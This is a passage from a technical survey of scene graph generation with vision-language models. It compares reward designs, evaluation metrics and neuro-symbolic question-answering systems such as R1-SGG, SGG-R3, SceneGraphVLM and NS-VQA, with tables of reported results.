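On the same VG150 images, MotifNet had a higher recall (27.2%) but a lower mean recall (7.8%) than R1-SGG. So R1-SGG was better at rare predicates, despite being much worse at detecting objects.

R1-SGG's vocabulary is less open than its format suggests. In the main experiments, the prompt lists the dataset's object categories and predicates. Removing the lists lowered recall by only one point on VG150 and two on PSG, but the model had already learned the dataset's wording from its training examples. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on VG150 and tested it on PSG, recall was 9.1% instead of 43.5%. A version trained with rewards but no fine-tuning reached 13.8%.

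### Rare predicates

In *SGG-R3*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of training examples for rare predicates. They gave a larger VLM the annotated objects in each training image and had it write additional relations between them. A filter kept a new triplet only if its wording was similar enough to at least one annotated triplet for that image. This removes many odd statements, but the filter compares only text and doesn't check the relations against the image. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some false relations may remain.

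They also changed the reward so that rare predicates count for more. The weight of predicate $p$ is $w(p) = w_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{inc}}\,\alpha(p)$, with

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{\log(1/f_p) - \log(1/f_{\max})}{\log(1/f_{\min}) - \log(1/f_{\max})}$$

where $f_p$ is the predicate's frequency in the training data, and $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest frequencies of any predicate. The most frequent predicate gets $\alpha = 0$ and the rarest gets $\alpha = 1$. If the most frequent one occurs 100,000 times and the rarest 10 times, a predicate with 1,000 occurrences gets 0.5. Another part of the reward gives credit for triplets that are close in meaning to a group of annotated ones.

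The additional relations helped more than the new reward. After both training stages, the added relations raised recall for the rarest group of predicates from 4.8% to 8.1% on VG150 and from 24.8% to 34.1% on PSG. Replacing a standard recall reward with the new one accounted for only 0.9 and 1.8 points. Even so, recall on VG150 was 37.0% for the most frequent group, more than four times the recall for the rarest.

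Feng and colleagues compared SGG-R3 with R1-SGG on the same images and with the same fixed vocabulary. SGG-R3 had a recall of 30.7% and a mean recall of 14.5% on the VG150 validation set, and 52.5% and 44.3% on PSG. It has only three billion parameters, but it starts from a newer base model than R1-SGG, Qwen2.5-VL, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

### Invented objects and long outputs

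A reward based on recall has an obvious flaw: a model can earn more of it by writing more relations, true or false. Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026), in *SceneGraphVLM*, add rewards for *precision*, the share of predicted relations that match an annotation, and for F1, which combines precision and recall. They also subtract a penalty for unmatched objects and another for unmatched relations. The penalty for relations is

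$$P_{\text{rel}} = w \left( \frac{|\hat{E}| - M_R}{|\hat{E}|} \right)^2$$

where $|\hat{E}|$ is the number of predicted relations and $M_R$ the number that match. With $w = 1$, a graph with two unmatched relations out of ten loses 0.04, and a graph with five loses 0.25. Since the annotations are incomplete, the penalty also discourages some true statements.

To shorten the output, Makarov and colleagues replaced JSON with TOON, which lists the field names once in a header and then gives each object as a row. This reduced the average PSG annotation from 399 tokens to 323. Their model, based on a VLM with 0.8 billion parameters, writes a graph in 0.64 seconds, while R1-SGG took 8.56 seconds in their test. The format saves only 19% of the tokens, so the smaller model and shorter graphs more likely explain most of the difference.

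### How good the graphs are on ordinary photographs

Makarov and colleagues also tested R1-SGG and several commercial VLMs on PSG, whose images are everyday photographs. The table shows the models' results under the usual strict matching of labels and boxes.

| | Object precision | Object recall | Relation precision | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.4% | 16.7% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
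| Gemini-3-flash | 31.2% | 30.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-SGG | 47.6% | 38.0% | 10.5% | 36.4% |
| SceneGraphVLM, fine-tuning only | 63.2% | 58.9% | 27.2% | 19.4% |
| SceneGraphVLM, with rewards | 67.9% | 60.1% | 33.8% | 21.7% |

In the most precise graphs, about two thirds of the objects and one third of the relations match the annotations. Nearly four fifths of the annotated relations are missing. R1-SGG finds more of the annotated relations, but only about one in ten of the relations it writes matches an annotation. These graphs can suggest what is in a photograph, but they aren't a reliable record of it.

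Exact matching counts "person" as wrong where the annotator wrote "man", so Makarov and colleagues had another language model decide whether differing labels meant the same thing. Gemini-3-flash improved a lot on objects, with recall rising to 50.9%. SceneGraphVLM's relation precision rose only to 37.2% and its relation recall to 24.1%, so synonyms explain little of its shortfall. Correct relations that the annotators left out explain an unknown part of the low precision, but they can't explain the low recall.

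The commercial models had no training on PSG, and both are among the smaller models in their families, so these scores don't show what the largest current models can do.

Scores from other papers aren't comparable with those in this table. R1-SGG's relation recall on PSG is 36.4% here but 43.5% in the paper by Chen and colleagues, because Makarov and colleagues filtered the test images and matched relations differently. For PGSG on VG150, with only the image as input, Guang and colleagues list a recall@100 of 36.8% while Feng and colleagues list 23.6%, a gap larger than most improvements claimed for new systems.

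Open-vocabulary scores are even harder to compare. CAGE-SGG reaches a mean recall@50 of 15.9% on VG150 when it trains on all 50 predicates. Xiao and colleagues report 10.4%, but some of the predicates in their test had not appeared in training.

Detectors also remain competitive. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, DSGG, a transformer that isn't a VLM, had a recall of 38.5% and a mean recall of 17.3% on the VG150 test set, compared with 36.0% and 14.8% for SGG-R3. On PSG, SGG-R3 was ahead by 2.5 points in recall and about one point in mean recall. Feng and colleagues say SGG-R3 did worse on VG150 because detectors consider every pair of objects.

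### Asking for evidence, or for common sense

Some researchers try to make individual relations more trustworthy by having the system give reasons for them. Xiao and colleagues have a VLM write a short rationale for each pair of objects, describing, for example, where they are and what they are doing. A second model converts the rationale into a vector and compares it with vectors for the available predicates. During training, a rationale receives a higher reward the less it resembles rationales for other pairs, which discourages generic text. But this reward does not check the rationale against the image, and Xiao and colleagues state that a distinctive rationale may still be visually wrong. Readers may find such a rationale convincing because it is specific.

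CAGE-SGG tests the evidence instead of describing it. It first estimates which kinds of evidence a phrase depends on, such as contact, support, containment or depth. "Resting on", for example, should depend mainly on support and contact. It then scores the relation three times: normally ($s$), with that evidence removed or altered ($s^-$), and with something irrelevant changed, such as the background ($s^0$). The results combine into

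$$q = \mathrm{softplus}(s - s^-) - \lambda\,|s - s^0|$$

Softplus is a smooth function that is always positive and grows with its input. A relation does well if its score falls when the evidence disappears and stays the same when the background changes. This resembles the subtraction Tang and colleagues used, but here which evidence is altered depends on the predicate.

The final score is $s$ plus a multiple of $q$, so the test adjusts the ranking without excluding any relation outright. Even if removing the evidence changes nothing, softplus still adds about 0.69 before weighting, and a relation with a high enough $s$ can stay in the graph.

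Guang and colleagues report that 12.8% of CAGE-SGG's confident relations failed such tests, compared with 20.7% for the best earlier system and 28.6% for MotifNet. The comparison favours CAGE-SGG because it was trained on the same kind of test, and no person checked whether the failed relations were false. Recall against human annotations is better evidence, and adding the verification step raised mean recall on unseen predicates from 13.6% to 16.5%. On a set of common object pairs in unusual relations, such as a person beside a horse instead of riding it, CAGE-SGG was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the best earlier system.

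*Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (Neau, Baloch and colleagues, 2026) instead checks relations against explicit rules, which a program derives from the training annotations. For example, a vehicle has at most one driver, and a person's bounding box must overlap the box of a cup they are holding. A logic solver then selects the most probable set of relations that obeys the rules. For one photograph, a detector had output eight people driving the same train, and the solver replaced the surplus "driving" relations with more plausible ones such as "sitting on".

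On PSG, the share of relations that broke a rule fell from 11.6% to under 1%, as expected, since the solver enforces the same rules used to count violations. Recall@50 rose only from 37.3% to 38.3%. In a breakdown by rule, 685 rule applications replaced a wrong predicate with the annotated one, and 566 did the reverse. Some of these 566 errors came from inaccurate bounding boxes. For example, one person's box left out the hand that held a cup, so the solver rejected the correct predicate "holding".

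People can read the rules and trace each correction to the rules that caused it. But a graph can obey all of them and still be false. For example, it could label a man standing beside a bicycle as riding it, because that relation is plausible. Neau and colleagues tested the method on detectors, which supply ranked alternatives for each pair of objects. A VLM that writes a single graph as text doesn't, so the solver would have less to choose from.

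### The writer of the graph is opaque

Object detectors are opaque, as vision-language models are, but MotifNet has separate components for boxes, labels and predicates. In R1-SGG, a single network with billions of weights produces all three as it writes the graph. SGG-R3 writes the object categories first, then the boxes, then the relations. If a cup is missing from the graph, a reader can check whether it was already missing from the list of categories, but can't see why the network left it out.

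A test by Chen and colleagues shows how much object names alone can help VLMs identify relations. They gave VLMs the names of two objects and asked them to choose the annotated relation from four options, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA v1.5, an older open model, scored 61.9% with the original image, 54.2% with the objects blacked out, and 36.3% with the whole image replaced by noise. Qwen2-VL-7B, the base of R1-SGG, relied more on the image. Its score fell from 78.1% to 40.3% with the objects blacked out, and to zero with noise, which suggests that it stopped choosing an option. The black areas still show where the objects are, so the 40.3% may be partly due to their positions.

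Earlier text can also influence later text across images. For video, SceneGraphVLM can receive the previous frame's graph as part of its prompt. Makarov and colleagues score these graphs by averaging F1 for objects and relations. The score was 0.688 when human annotators had written the previous graph and 0.365 when the model had written it. Part of the difference arises because neighbouring frames are so similar that an annotated graph of one is nearly correct for the next. But the model can also repeat a wrong object from one frame in the next, and the second graph doesn't show whether the object came from the image or from the prompt.

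The hardest part of understanding the photograph is recognizing the man, the bench and the relation between them. The VLM does this before it writes the graph, so the graph doesn't make this step transparent. A reader can't tell from it why the VLM wrote "sits on", or which other relations it might have written.

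## How to tell whether a scene graph is correct and sufficient

A person can check a relation such as "man, sits on, bench" against the photograph without knowing how the network produced it. Doing this for thousands of images takes too long, so researchers usually compare graphs with human annotations, which leave out most true relations. A graph with no false statements may still lack the fact needed to answer a question, so correctness and sufficiency need separate tests.

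### What recall leaves out

Neau sorted 39,516 edges that a version of RelateAnything produced for the PSG test images. Of these, 11.1% matched an annotated triplet and 10.6% gave a different predicate for an annotated pair. The remaining 78.3% connected pairs with no annotated relation in either direction. About 11% of the edges are correct if these unannotated pairs have no relation, and at least 89% are correct if all the edges between them are true. The annotations can't narrow this range, and recall is the same at both ends because it counts only annotated triplets.

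In another test, Neau scored one set of predictions twice with average precision, which falls when false triplets rank above true ones. The score was 0.035 out of 1 when every unlabelled pair was treated as false, and 0.56 when only relations that a person had accepted or rejected were counted.

Several predicates can also fit the same pair. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) gives the example of a person who is "on", "standing on" and "supported by" a skateboard, though the dataset may list only one of these. In Neau's count, the most common mismatch on annotated pairs was "in" where the annotator had written "on". Neau attributes most of these mismatches to vocabulary, but some may be real errors, such as "beside" in place of "in front of".

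One remedy is to let each pair of objects contribute several predicates to the ranked list. The survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) considers this more reliable because the data contain many synonyms and wrong labels. Allowing several predicates raised the Recall@50 of Neau's model by 11.6 points on VG150 and 19 points on PSG. But a model can then list "on", "standing on" and "riding" for the same person and horse and get credit if any of them matches, while a reader has to work out which to believe.

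Optimizing for recall can make a graph less accurate. RelateAnything includes a score for how likely annotators are to have labelled a pair. Keeping this score raised recall on the usual benchmarks, but removing it made the model better at telling true from false statements about positions such as "above" and "behind" in SpatialSense. The gain was 0.03 to 0.05 for each of these predicates, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

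### Asking people about individual edges

In *Haystack*, Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues (2023) collected explicit negatives, which are statements that a person has checked and rejected. They used a scene graph model to search 11 million photographs for pairs of objects likely to be related by a rare predicate, such as "jumping from". Annotators then viewed one highlighted pair at a time and decided whether that predicate fitted, another fitted better, or the objects were unrelated. They made more than 25,000 judgements on about 11,300 images, and only 9% of the proposed relations were correct.

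With negatives available, Lorenz and colleagues could measure how well a model distinguishes true from false cases of one predicate. Their score, P-AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. For "playing with", an older generator called VCTree had a P-AUC of 0.91 but a Recall@50 of zero on PSG. It usually scored true cases above false ones, but it nearly always ranked other predicates and pairs higher still, so a reader of its graphs would almost never see "playing with".

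To estimate the share of edges in a finished graph that are true, people have to judge the edges that a system outputs. P-AUC doesn't give this share because it measures ranking, and the 9% doesn't either, because the model had picked out unusual candidates.

*VIZOR* (Madhavaram, Sengar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated graphs of eight three-dimensional indoor scenes by having three people judge each edge. An edge counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. On average, 67% of the edges were correct, compared with 88% of the object descriptions. The share of correct edges ranged from 52% to 87% across scenes. A scene had 276 edges on average, so a typical graph contained roughly 90 incorrect ones.

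VIZOR defines "left" and "right" by the direction each object faces, so that the relations don't change when the viewer moves. If it gets the front of a chair wrong, several relations to that chair are likely to be wrong too, so a reader who finds one wrong "left of" edge should check the other edges that use the same object as a reference. Symmetrical objects were a particular problem, with 241 failures in 638 cases.

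Judging the relations a system outputs measures precision but can't reveal the ones it missed. *RelWitness* (2026) proposes a partial solution for three-dimensional scenes. It pools predictions from several systems and asks annotators to label each prediction as supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not observable. If at least two annotators label an unlisted relation as supported, it joins the list of relations that a system should have found. This recovers many omitted relations, but not those that every system missed. The annotators also see the model's evidence for each relation, which may make them more willing to accept it.

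Precision has a weakness of its own, because a system can raise it by stating only the obvious. Neau had a VLM judge individual relations from RelateAnything and OvSGTR. Out of about ten relations per image, the judge accepted 4.07 from RelateAnything and 4.33 from OvSGTR, but two thirds of OvSGTR's relations were "on". Neau therefore weighted each accepted relation by how unusual its predicate is:

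$$I = \sum_{r\ \text{accepted}} -\log_2 p(\text{predicate of } r)$$

Here $p$ is the predicate's share of the PSG training data. An accepted "on" scores 2.31 bits and an accepted "riding" scores 7.04. RelateAnything led with 18.6 bits per image to 13.4. The judge was far from perfect, since it also accepted about 20% of relations whose predicate Neau had deliberately swapped, although some of those may have been true.

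### Whether the graph contains the answer

A simulator avoids incomplete annotation because it records every object and its position. Pandey and colleagues used a simulator to test scene graphs as the memory of an agent that walks through several rooms of a house. MomaGraph-R1, a VLM trained to write scene graphs, generated a graph for each frame. A program then merged the graphs into a text listing the objects in each room, their relations, and when each type of object first and last appeared. The test had 800 multiple-choice questions about 200 walks, such as whether the agent saw a sink before or after a houseplant.

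Pandey and colleagues define *answerability* as the share of questions that a fixed set of rules answers correctly from the graph alone. If $r$ is the rule-based reader, $g_i$ the graph, $q_i$ the question and $a_i$ the correct answer, then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(g_i, q_i) = a_i\big]$$

For the question about the sink and the houseplant, the reader compares their first appearances. For "Which of these did the robot see in the Bathroom?", it picks the only option that the graph places there. If the evidence is missing or more than one option fits, the reader gives no answer, which counts as wrong. Unlike a trained model, it can't guess from what is usual in houses.

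The original graphs contained only 24.1% of the visible object types and 1.1% of the relations, and even within 1.5 metres of the agent they included only 8.3% of small objects. The room label changed 13.6 times per walk, although the agent changed rooms only 2.1 times. Some of these errors occurred because the VLM was prompted to list only doors, hallways and similar structures whenever the agent was outside the target room, so the figures don't show the best the VLM could do.

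Pandey and colleagues made four repairs:

1. They doubled the width and height of the images from 256 to 512 pixels.
2. They replaced the prompt with one that lists 106 object types and asks for every visible object.
3. They fitted rules on separate validation data that rename or delete types the VLM often gets wrong. For example, "Desk" becomes "DiningTable".
4. They divided each walk at the doors and gave each segment a single room label.

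| Graphs | Object precision | Object recall | Object F1 | Correct room | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8% | 24.1% | 31.6% | 45.2% | 27.2% |
| Repairs 1 and 2 | 47.5% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 36.2% |
| Repairs 1 to 3 | 65.7% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| All four | 65.7% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 71.8% | 37.4% |
| All four, fewer deletions | 57.1% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 71.8% | 39.9% |

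The third repair raised object F1 from 48.8% to 56.3% but lowered answerability from 36.2% to 35.2%. It deleted 25 object types, and some questions about order needed them. Answerability for those questions fell from 46.6% to 32.9%. The overall drop of one point is within the margin of error, but deleting only nine types (last row) gave a slightly lower F1 and an answerability 2.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 4 points).

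The fourth repair also had mixed effects. Answerability rose from 32.8% to 59.5% for questions about how many rooms the agent had visited, but fell from 40.7% to 24.8% for questions about which object was in a given room. The graphs assign each object to the room the agent is in, so a bed seen from the kitchen through an open door is recorded as being in the kitchen. A perfect list of visible objects scores 59.9% with objects assigned this way, compared with 80.4% with objects assigned to their real rooms. The 37.4% is therefore better judged against a ceiling of about 60%.

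Answerability also barely tests the relations between objects. The rules use object types, rooms, counts and times, but not relations such as whether a cup is left of a plate. The repaired graphs still contained only 4.4% of the relations. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the predicted relations given to a trained question-answering model with the simulator's true ones, the model's accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

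They trained such models separately for each kind of memory and blanked the image when the models answered. Accuracy was 64.8% with no memory, 71.4% with the original graphs, 75.9% with the repaired ones and 83.4% with perfect graphs from the simulator. The repairs closed a little over a third of the 12-point gap between the original and perfect graphs, and most of that gain was on questions about when things happened. Always choosing the most common training answer for each type of question scored 49.4%, higher than the rule-based reader scored with any predicted graph.

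On real video, the graphs made answers worse. Pandey and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, 2,362 questions about scans of real rooms and gave it 16 frames from each scan. It scored 47.3 with the frames alone, 44.0 with a scene graph added, and 43.8 with the graph of a different room added. On counting questions, adding the right graph lowered its score from 46.5 to 35.3. They suggest that the extra text may have distracted the model from the frames, that the graph may have contradicted the frames, or that the model may not have used the graph's content. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used only one graph writer and one answering model, and it left out the third and fourth repairs.

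Pandey and colleagues call all their test comparisons exploratory because they had seen test results while choosing some of the repairs. They say the final system should be run once on houses nobody has used before. The rules cover only eight question templates. The fourth repair takes the door crossings from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate them. With 10% of the crossings missing, answerability fell from 37.4% to 36.1%.

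### Keeping only the more reliable edges

If a system can estimate how likely each edge is to be true, it can leave out the doubtful ones. This raises precision but lowers *coverage*, the share of edges it keeps. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, tested a way to do this for the relations "left", "right", "above", "below" and "near".

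After a VLM states a relation, a separate object detector locates both objects, and a program compares the centres of their boxes. A small model then estimates the probability that the statement is true. It uses the agreement between the VLM and the boxes, how much the boxes overlap, the detector's confidence and the VLM's own confidence. The VLM's confidence accounted for only 12.7% of the four signals' total importance. The system keeps an edge if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

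| Target accuracy | Precision of kept edges | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| 70% | 76.8% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 12.2% |

These results are for BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023, on 312 test examples. Imran and Lee's abstract gives a more favourable result, with precision rising from 52.1% to 78.3% while 68.2% of the edges remain. That can't be right if 68.2% is a share of all edges. Of every 100 original edges, filtering would keep about 53 correct ones, but only about 52 were correct to begin with. The table is safer to rely on, and it shows that reaching a precision of about 77% removes three quarters of the edges. Newer VLMs may make fewer errors, and filtering their edges could remove a quite different share.

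The method also depends on the detector. If the detector misses one of the objects, the edge gets a confidence of zero, even when the VLM was right. Box centres can help check "left of", but they can't show whether a hand is holding a cup or only near it.

The meaning of a confidence score depends on the data used to fit it. Neau fitted one version to the annotations, so it estimates how likely an annotator was to write the triplet down. Another version uses human judgements of true and false statements, so it estimates how likely a person is to accept the triplet as true. Someone checking a graph needs the second version. By its estimate, 41% of the edges were true when RelateAnything produced 18.2 edges per image, and 56% were true when a higher threshold reduced the number to 6.1.

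### Interpreting an edge, and interpreting a gap

An edge's reliability depends on the generator, the predicate and the threshold. VIZOR's average precision is 67%, so an inspector should expect about one in three of its edges to be false. Precision measured on similar images is therefore more useful to an inspector than a recall score, and an edge that matters to a decision is worth checking against the image.

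A missing edge is harder to interpret because the relation may be false, or the generator may have missed an object, assigned a different predicate, or scored the relation just below the threshold. The program that writes out the graph can also remove edges. The one Pandey and colleagues used keeps at most 24 relations per frame.

How much a gap reveals depends on recall measured against complete records. Let $p$ be the probability that a relation is true before anyone looks at the graph, and $R$ the share of true relations that the generator includes. If it never adds false ones, the probability that a missing relation is nevertheless true is

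$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{p\,(1-R)}{1-pR}$$

A relation that is as likely to hold as not has $p = 0.5$. With a recall of $R = 0.9$, its absence from the graph lowers that probability to 9%. With the 4.4% recall of the repaired graphs, its absence lowers the probability only to 49%. An inspector who finds no "cup, on, table" in such a graph has learned almost nothing about whether the cup is on the table and has to look at the image.

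## Answering questions by running a readable program over objects and relations

To answer a question from a scene graph, a system has to find the relevant objects, follow the relations between them and read off the answer. One approach is to translate the question into a short program that does this step by step. A person can read the program and, in some systems, the result of each step. Such systems are almost perfect on computer-generated scenes but much less accurate on photographs, mostly because the objects and relations they start from are often wrong.

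### One question, step by step

*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "What colour is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" This question is typical of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images with questions. According to *CLEVR-X* (2022), which adds written explanations to the dataset, each scene contains three to ten objects, each with a size, colour, material and shape. The scene records also contain the spatial relations for every pair of objects, unlike most annotations of photographs. Each question comes with a program that computes its answer.

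Here is an invented scene with five objects. The last column gives each object's position from left to right.

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | grey | metal | sphere | 3.0 |
| 2 | small | red | rubber | cube | 1.2 |
| 3 | small | blue | metal | cube | 4.5 |
| 4 | large | green | rubber | cylinder | 5.1 |
| 5 | small | yellow | metal | sphere | 2.0 |

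The steps below use the operations of NS-VQA, a system that Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*.

| Step | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| scene | lists all objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| filter_size[large] | keeps large objects | 1, 4 |
| filter_material[metal] | keeps metal objects | 1 |
| filter_shape[sphere] | keeps spheres | 1 |
| unique | takes the only object left | 1 |
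| relate_right | finds everything to its right | 3, 4 |
| filter_shape[cube] | keeps cubes | 3 |
| unique | takes the only object left | 3 |
| query_color | reads its colour | blue |

If the system mistook the blue cube for a cylinder, the second shape filter would return an empty list, and the next step would have no object to take. When a step receives the wrong kind of input, NS-VQA flags an error and picks a random answer from those the program's last step could give, in this case one of eight colours. A user can't tell from the word "green" alone that it was a guess, but can use the trace to find the step that failed and the wrong entry in the table.

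### Module networks and their attention masks

In a *module network*, each step is a small neural network, and the program determines which ones to connect and in what order. The network that Mascharka and colleagues built, TbD-net, passes an *attention mask* from step to step. This is a grid laid over the image with a number between 0 and 1 in each cell, and high numbers mark the regions that matter for the next step. A module that looks for metal objects computes

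$$m' = \sigma\big(\mathrm{conv}(m \odot F)\big)$$

where $F$ contains the image features, $m$ is the incoming mask and $m'$ the outgoing one. Multiplying by $m$ removes the features of regions that earlier steps ruled out. The convolutions, which are learned filters, then look for metal in what remains, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. "And" and "or" need no learning, because they take the smaller or the larger of two masks in each cell.

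TbD-net's modules receive the image features only after multiplication by the attention mask, so they can't learn to ignore the region it highlights, which some earlier networks could do. The mask is therefore part of the computation, whereas the attention picture that Mascharka and colleagues show for an older module network was computed afterwards, by tracing influence backwards from the output. When they changed the last step from identifying colour to identifying size, the picture for an earlier step changed too, even though that step had computed the same thing.

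The masks helped Mascharka and colleagues find two problems. The first version put faint attention on empty background. Later steps found no objects there, so this did little harm to the answers and training never removed it. The researchers added a small penalty for attention anywhere in the image, which the network could reduce by removing attention from the background. The masks also showed that a grid of 14 by 14 cells was too coarse to separate objects that stood close together. In one image, the network was asked about an object in a narrow gap, highlighted a blurred region and mistook a cylinder for a sphere. A grid of 28 by 28 cells corrected this.

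The readability of the masks was measured on 10,000 questions by how often the centre of a highlighted region fell on the right objects.

| Version of TbD-net | Mask precision | Mask recall | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With penalty | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| With penalty and finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

The rise in accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1% depended on the finer grid. Mascharka and colleagues credit both the grid and the penalty, but their own results show that the penalty alone slightly lowered accuracy. The penalty mainly made the masks easier to read.

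The step that handles relations is still a learned network. Given a mask on a purple cylinder, the module for "right" highlights the whole area to the cylinder's right, using a stack of convolutions wide enough to cover the image. A viewer can check that the module highlighted the correct side, but the mask doesn't show why it highlighted that area or whether it would do the same in an unusual scene. The precision and recall figures cover only the modules that find objects by their properties, not this one. The final step, which reads the colour, outputs a block of features that a viewer can't inspect as a mask.

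### Programs that run on a table or a graph

In NS-VQA, one network finds and labels the objects, a second estimates their positions, and a third translates the question into a program. Ordinary Python functions, rather than learned steps, then run the program on the resulting table of objects. For example, the function for "right of" compares coordinates, in code that anyone can read. The only opaque computation is in the three networks that fill in the table and write the program.

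Yi and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR, where people score 92.6%. They trained the object networks on 4,000 fully labelled images. The question translator first learned from 270 questions paired with programs, then improved through reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever its program gave the correct answer. When it started with only 90 of these questions, accuracy was 74.4%.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee correct programs. Many questions have only two possible answers, so a wrong program often produces the right one. According to Yi and colleagues, an earlier module network called IEP tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to the correct answer. Even after training on 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered only half of the correct programs. NS-VQA recovered 88% with 500 annotated programs and nearly all with 9,000. A user therefore has to check a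 program against the question before relying on it, even when the answer is right.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, NS-CL, trained only on images with questions and answers, without labelled objects or annotated programs. NS-CL stores each object as a vector, and its programs compare these vectors with a learned vector for each concept, such as "red" or "cube". *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) reports that NS-CL learned from scenes with few objects and simple questions, then handled larger scenes and harder questions, on which every system it was compared with did much worse. Because no labels fix the meaning of a concept like "cube" and training checks only the final answers, NS-CL could learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong set of meanings that still produces the right answers.

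A program can also run on a graph whose edges are uncertain. Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, give each object a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and each edge a weight $W_{ij}$. To follow a relation, their system computes

$$a' = \mathrm{norm}(W^{\top} a)$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ scales the result down if any entry exceeds 1. In the example scene, the weights after the first filters are $a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, because only the large metal sphere is left. If $W$ contains the edges for "right", its first row is $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the multiplication moves the weight to objects 3 and 4. If the system were only 70% sure that the blue cube is to the right of the sphere, the cube would get a weight of 0.7 instead of 1. The uncertainty then carries through to the answer, and a person can still read which edge it came from.

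### Familiar words in new combinations

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests whether systems trained on CLEVR can answer questions that combine familiar phrases in new ways. CLEVR contains phrases that match properties, such as "the same size as", and it contains "and" and "or", but never together. A person who understands "the same size as the red block" also understands it after the word "or". CLOSURE's seven tests pair CLEVR images with new questions that combine such known parts in ways that CLEVR's question generator never does.

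The table shows four of the tests. MAC is an end-to-end model that doesn't write a program. The last two columns are for module networks that received the correct program, so any errors come from the modules.

| Kind of question | NS-VQA | MAC | IEP's modules, true program | Redesigned modules, true program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrase inside a spatial one | 97.3% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
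| Matching phrase in a comparison | 96.1% | 65.3% | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| Matching phrase after "or" | 69.5% | 75.2% | 44.8% | 91.5% |
| Matching phrase after "and" | 33.3% | 63.7% | 64.9% | 86.3% |

NS-VQA did well on the first two tests and badly on "and" and "or", where its results also varied widely between training runs. Only the component that writes the program was learned in this experiment, so errors in the program account for all of the lost accuracy. A user can find these errors by reading the program. If the question is about "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object", for example, the user can look for the "or" and check whether it joins the right two phrases.

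IEP's modules failed in a way that is harder to notice. Even with the correct program, they answered fewer than half of the "or" questions correctly. Reading the program would not have revealed the error, because a module's name doesn't determine what it does when it follows an unfamiliar module. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that these modules pass too much information to each other. When they redesigned the modules to pass a single vector instead of a large block of features, accuracy with the correct program rose in all seven tests.

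Training the program writer on 36 new questions per test, along with their programs, raised NS-VQA's score to 100% on all seven tests. When given the questions without the programs, NS-VQA had to find the programs by trial and error and reached only 51.2% on the "and" questions. Bahdanau and colleagues found that it gave the correct programs such low probabilities that it never tried them. MAC improved to between 81% and 99%.

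Questions written by people cause similar trouble. NS-VQA scored 99.8% on CLEVR, but its best score on CLEVR-Humans, which pairs CLEVR images with such questions, was 67.8%. Perception can explain little of the drop, because the images are the same. Bahdanau and colleagues note that some of these questions, such as "Are all the balls small?", need kinds of reasoning that CLEVR doesn't cover.

### Perfect and predicted graphs

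Researchers measure how much accuracy is lost to perception by running the same program on a perfect graph, taken from human annotation or a simulator's records, and on what the system detects. They can measure the loss from the program by replacing the correct program with a predicted one. Shi and colleagues did both on CLEVR and also used CoGenT, a version in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. For example, cubes can be blue but never red in training, and the reverse in testing.

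In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on GQA, a dataset of photographs with human-written scene graphs. GQA also has software-generated questions, each with its own program.

| Data | Perfect graph, true program | Detected objects, true program | Detected objects, predicted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 100% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| CoGenT, swapped colours | 100% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
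| GQA | 96% | 51.9% | 51.5% |

On all three datasets, nearly all the lost accuracy comes from perception. On GQA, accuracy drops by about 44 points when the model has to detect the objects instead of being given them, and by 0.4 points when it has to predict the program. The 44 is approximate because the 96% comes from a different set of questions than the other two figures. Amizadeh and colleagues checked the remaining 4% by hand and traced almost all of it to mistakes in the annotated graphs or programs.

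The program caused only a tiny loss on the three datasets, but software generated all their questions from templates, so the test questions closely resembled those used to train the program writer. The loss can be far larger when the wording changes, as results on CLOSURE and CLEVR-Humans show.

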